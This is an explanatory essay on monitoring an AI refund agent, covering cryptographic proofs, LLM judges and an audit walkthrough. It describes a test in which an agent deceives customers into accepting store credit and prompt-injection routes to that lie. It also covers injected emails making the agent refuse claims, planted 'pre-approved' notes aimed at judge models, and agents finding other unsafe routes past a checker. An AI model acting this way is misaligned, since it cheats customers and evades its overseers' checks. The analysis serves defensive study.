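An agent can do harm without moving any money. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a test in which the operator tells a support agent to avoid refunds to customers' cards. In the sample replies, the agent claims that accounts marked for closure follow a "different settlement path" and can receive only store credit. The agent succeeds if the customer accepts the credit and never realises that a card refund was available.

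An attacker could inject text that instructs the agent to tell the same lie. If the customer believes it and gives up, the refund monitor has no refund to check. The shop's log would show no violation, and every refund the shop did pay would still have a valid proof.

The shop can prevent some of this by using templates for important statements. Ordinary code would fill in the amount, the card and the reason for a refusal from the shop's records, and the model couldn't change them. This works well for messages like "We have refunded $149 to your card", but not for a customer with an unusual problem, who needs an answer that nobody has written in advance.

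If the agent may also write free text, it can contradict the template in the next sentence. A monitor needs another model to check free text, and it can check only the replies that pass through it. In both Sapien and FORGE, the final reply doesn't pass through the monitor.

### Refusing to do the task

An email could also persuade the agent to stop answering, or to reject every claim that mentions lamps. Tiffany and colleagues state that their system does not protect against this, because an agent that does nothing makes no unauthorised call.

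A separate program can detect the problem, though. It could send a person every claim that the agent has refused, or has left unanswered for 24 hours. Reviewing these claims takes staff time, and an attacker can add to the work by submitting hundreds of worthless claims.

Rules that block actions can themselves prevent the agent from finishing its work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey gives the finding its lowest certainty grade. Dantas and colleagues recommend reporting the *safe success rate*,

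(tasks completed correctly and within the rules) / (all tasks).

An agent that refuses everything has perfect compliance and a safe success rate of zero.

### Harm that no rule mentions

The shop's three rules are about money, so they don't stop the agent from emailing a customer forty times, revealing another customer's address, or advising someone to test a smashed lamp by plugging it in. The shop can often write a rule against a harm like these once somebody thinks of it, but nobody can list every possible harm beforehand.

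The alternative is to list what the agent may do and prohibit the rest. This suits a refund agent, which needs only a few tools with a few arguments each. It is harder for a general assistant because whoever writes the list has to predict how each task will go. In one of Sapien's failures, the hotel's name was "London Luxury Hotel" in the policy but "London Luxury" in the database.

With Sapien's policies, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy. But when a policy blocked a call, the agent often couldn't recover, and it failed in 11 of the 20 runs where this happened. Tasks also took longer, averaging 66 to 144 seconds compared with 12 to 62 without a policy, mostly because a model had to write the policy first.

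### Why "was this refund deserved?" resists a rule

If the shop added the simplest fourth rule to its policy, "Refund only customers who deserve it," a monitor couldn't enforce it as written, partly because the shop lacks the necessary facts. A customer who received a broken lamp and a customer who dropped one can send the same email and the same kind of photo. No rule, person or model can distinguish the two customers from the email and photo alone.

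The word "deserve" also has no fixed boundary. A manager might refund someone who reports the damage three weeks late because they were in hospital, or refuse someone who has reported five broken lamps this year. The manager can recognise these reasons without having listed them in advance, but a formula can use only the facts in its vocabulary.

*Bounded Loops* argues that many requirements that seem to need judgement can become exact tests. For instance, "the prose is readable" becomes "sentences average at most 25 words". For a runbook (a set of operating instructions), "complete" becomes "seven required headings are present, and each has text beneath it". An earlier version of that test didn't check for text, so it accepted a runbook that had only the headings.

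The shop could similarly replace "deserved" with "the customer reported damage within 14 days of delivery and sent a photo showing the lamp's serial number". A monitor could enforce this if it had a reliable way to read the number. But the test would reject a customer who missed the deadline because they were in hospital, and accept one who dropped the lamp on the second day. A proof would show only that a refund passed the test, so a dishonest customer would try to meet its conditions.

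### Adding a model as a judge

The usual reply is that a language model could judge whether the claim is plausible by reading the email and looking at the photo and the customer's history. The theorem in *Bounded Loops* implies that if the shop requires the model's approval in addition to the formula, false approvals can't increase, though refusals of honest refund requests can.

Suppose 1,000 requests satisfy the three rules, and 950 of them are deserved. The judge rejects 80% of the 50 undeserved requests and 4% of the deserved ones.

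| Arrangement | Undeserved refunds paid | Deserved refunds refused |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 50 | 0 |
| Formula and judge must both approve | 10 | 38 |
| Both must approve, but injected text fools the judge every time | 50 | 38 |
| Approval from either is enough | 50, plus any rule-breaking refund the judge approves | 0 |

In the last row, the judge could approve the $10,000 refund that the formula blocks. The software in *Bounded Loops* therefore does not allow checks to be combined in this way.

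The theorem guarantees only that the number of undeserved refunds won't rise above 50. Reducing it to 10 depends entirely on the judge's accuracy. A customer who can retry has a better chance than the table shows. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of fooling the judge, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The shop should record a refusal against the order, so that a reworded email doesn't get a fresh decision.

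The guarantee also disappears if the shop relaxes its formula because it now has a judge. If it raises the limit for unapproved refunds from $200 to $500, an attacker only has to get past the judge to receive a $500 refund that previously needed a person's approval.

Judges can resist some attacks. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a judge model that checks each proposed change against the policy and the conversation, with instructions to trust only facts that tools have confirmed. An agent with this judge still did substantially better than one without it when attackers falsely claimed authorisation or planted a note saying that a change was "pre-approved". In two cases where the judge still approved a prohibited change, the planted note doesn't seem to have been the cause. The judge explicitly rejected the note in one case and misjudged eligibility in the other. Judges can also make mistakes without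 being attacked, as the guardrail that missed 46% of unsafe items did.

Filtering out harm also has theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some contrived language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones.

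### Auditing "every refund is cryptographically proven compliant"

Suppose the shop publishes this claim about its refunds in March and hires an outside auditor to check it. The auditor might ask these questions, in this order:

1. *What does the claim cover?* It gives no policy version and doesn't say whether it includes refunds made by staff. The shop explains that it means version 3 of the policy and every refund in March. The auditor writes this down before opening any records.
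2. *Does the formula match the policy?* The auditor goes through both with the manager who wrote the policy and tries some cases. The formula blocks a second $149 refund on a $149 order, and a $201 refund without approval. It allows an ordinary $149 refund.
3. *What does each proof establish?* The auditor reads the program whose fingerprint the proofs contain. It tests all three rules and ties each proof to one order, amount, card and policy version. If it had tested only the $200 limit, the audit could have ended here.
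4. *Are the proofs valid?* The agent's refunds come with 1,200 proofs, and the auditor's own copy of the verifier accepts them all. The auditor also obtains an independent review of the proof system, including tests in which a dishonest prover tries to prove false statements.
5. *Does every payment have a proof?* The auditor gets a list of refunds directly from the card processor. It contains 1,203. The agent's 1,200 match their proofs in amount and card, but staff made the other three by hand. One of these raised the total on a $149 order to $298.
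6. *Were the facts true?* The auditor compares the prices, earlier refunds and cards in the proofs with the processor's records of the original payments. For the 41 refunds above $200, the auditor traces each approval to a manager's login and asks the managers to confirm them. Everything matches, and the staff refund that broke the limit came after the agent's.
7. *Were the refunds deserved?* The claim doesn't say so, but many customers will read it that way. The auditor picks 100 of the agent's refunds at random and finds no evidence of damage for four. If these four were undeserved, the 95% confidence interval for the share of undeserved refunds would run from about 1% to 10%.
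8. *Who should have received a refund but didn't?* The auditor reviews a sample of claims that the agent refused or never answered. The proofs can't help with this, because a refund that never happened has no proof.

The fifth answer makes the published claim false. Three refunds have no proof, and one of them broke the policy. The shop could never have learned this from its own collection of proofs.

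The processor's records also let the auditor check the first two rules with simple arithmetic. The cryptographic proofs are more useful to people who can't see those records and to a payment gateway that has to decide before the money leaves.

On this evidence, the strongest sentence the shop can truthfully publish is:

> An independent auditor checked each of the 1,200 refunds our AI agent paid in March. For each refund, the auditor verified a cryptographic proof that it met the three rules in version 3 of our refund policy, and checked the facts used in the proof against our card processor's records and our managers' approvals.

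Alongside it, the shop should publish the three rules, disclose the three staff refunds, and state that the proofs don't show whether a customer deserved the money. The shop can't claim anything about "every refund" until it sends staff refunds through the same gateway.
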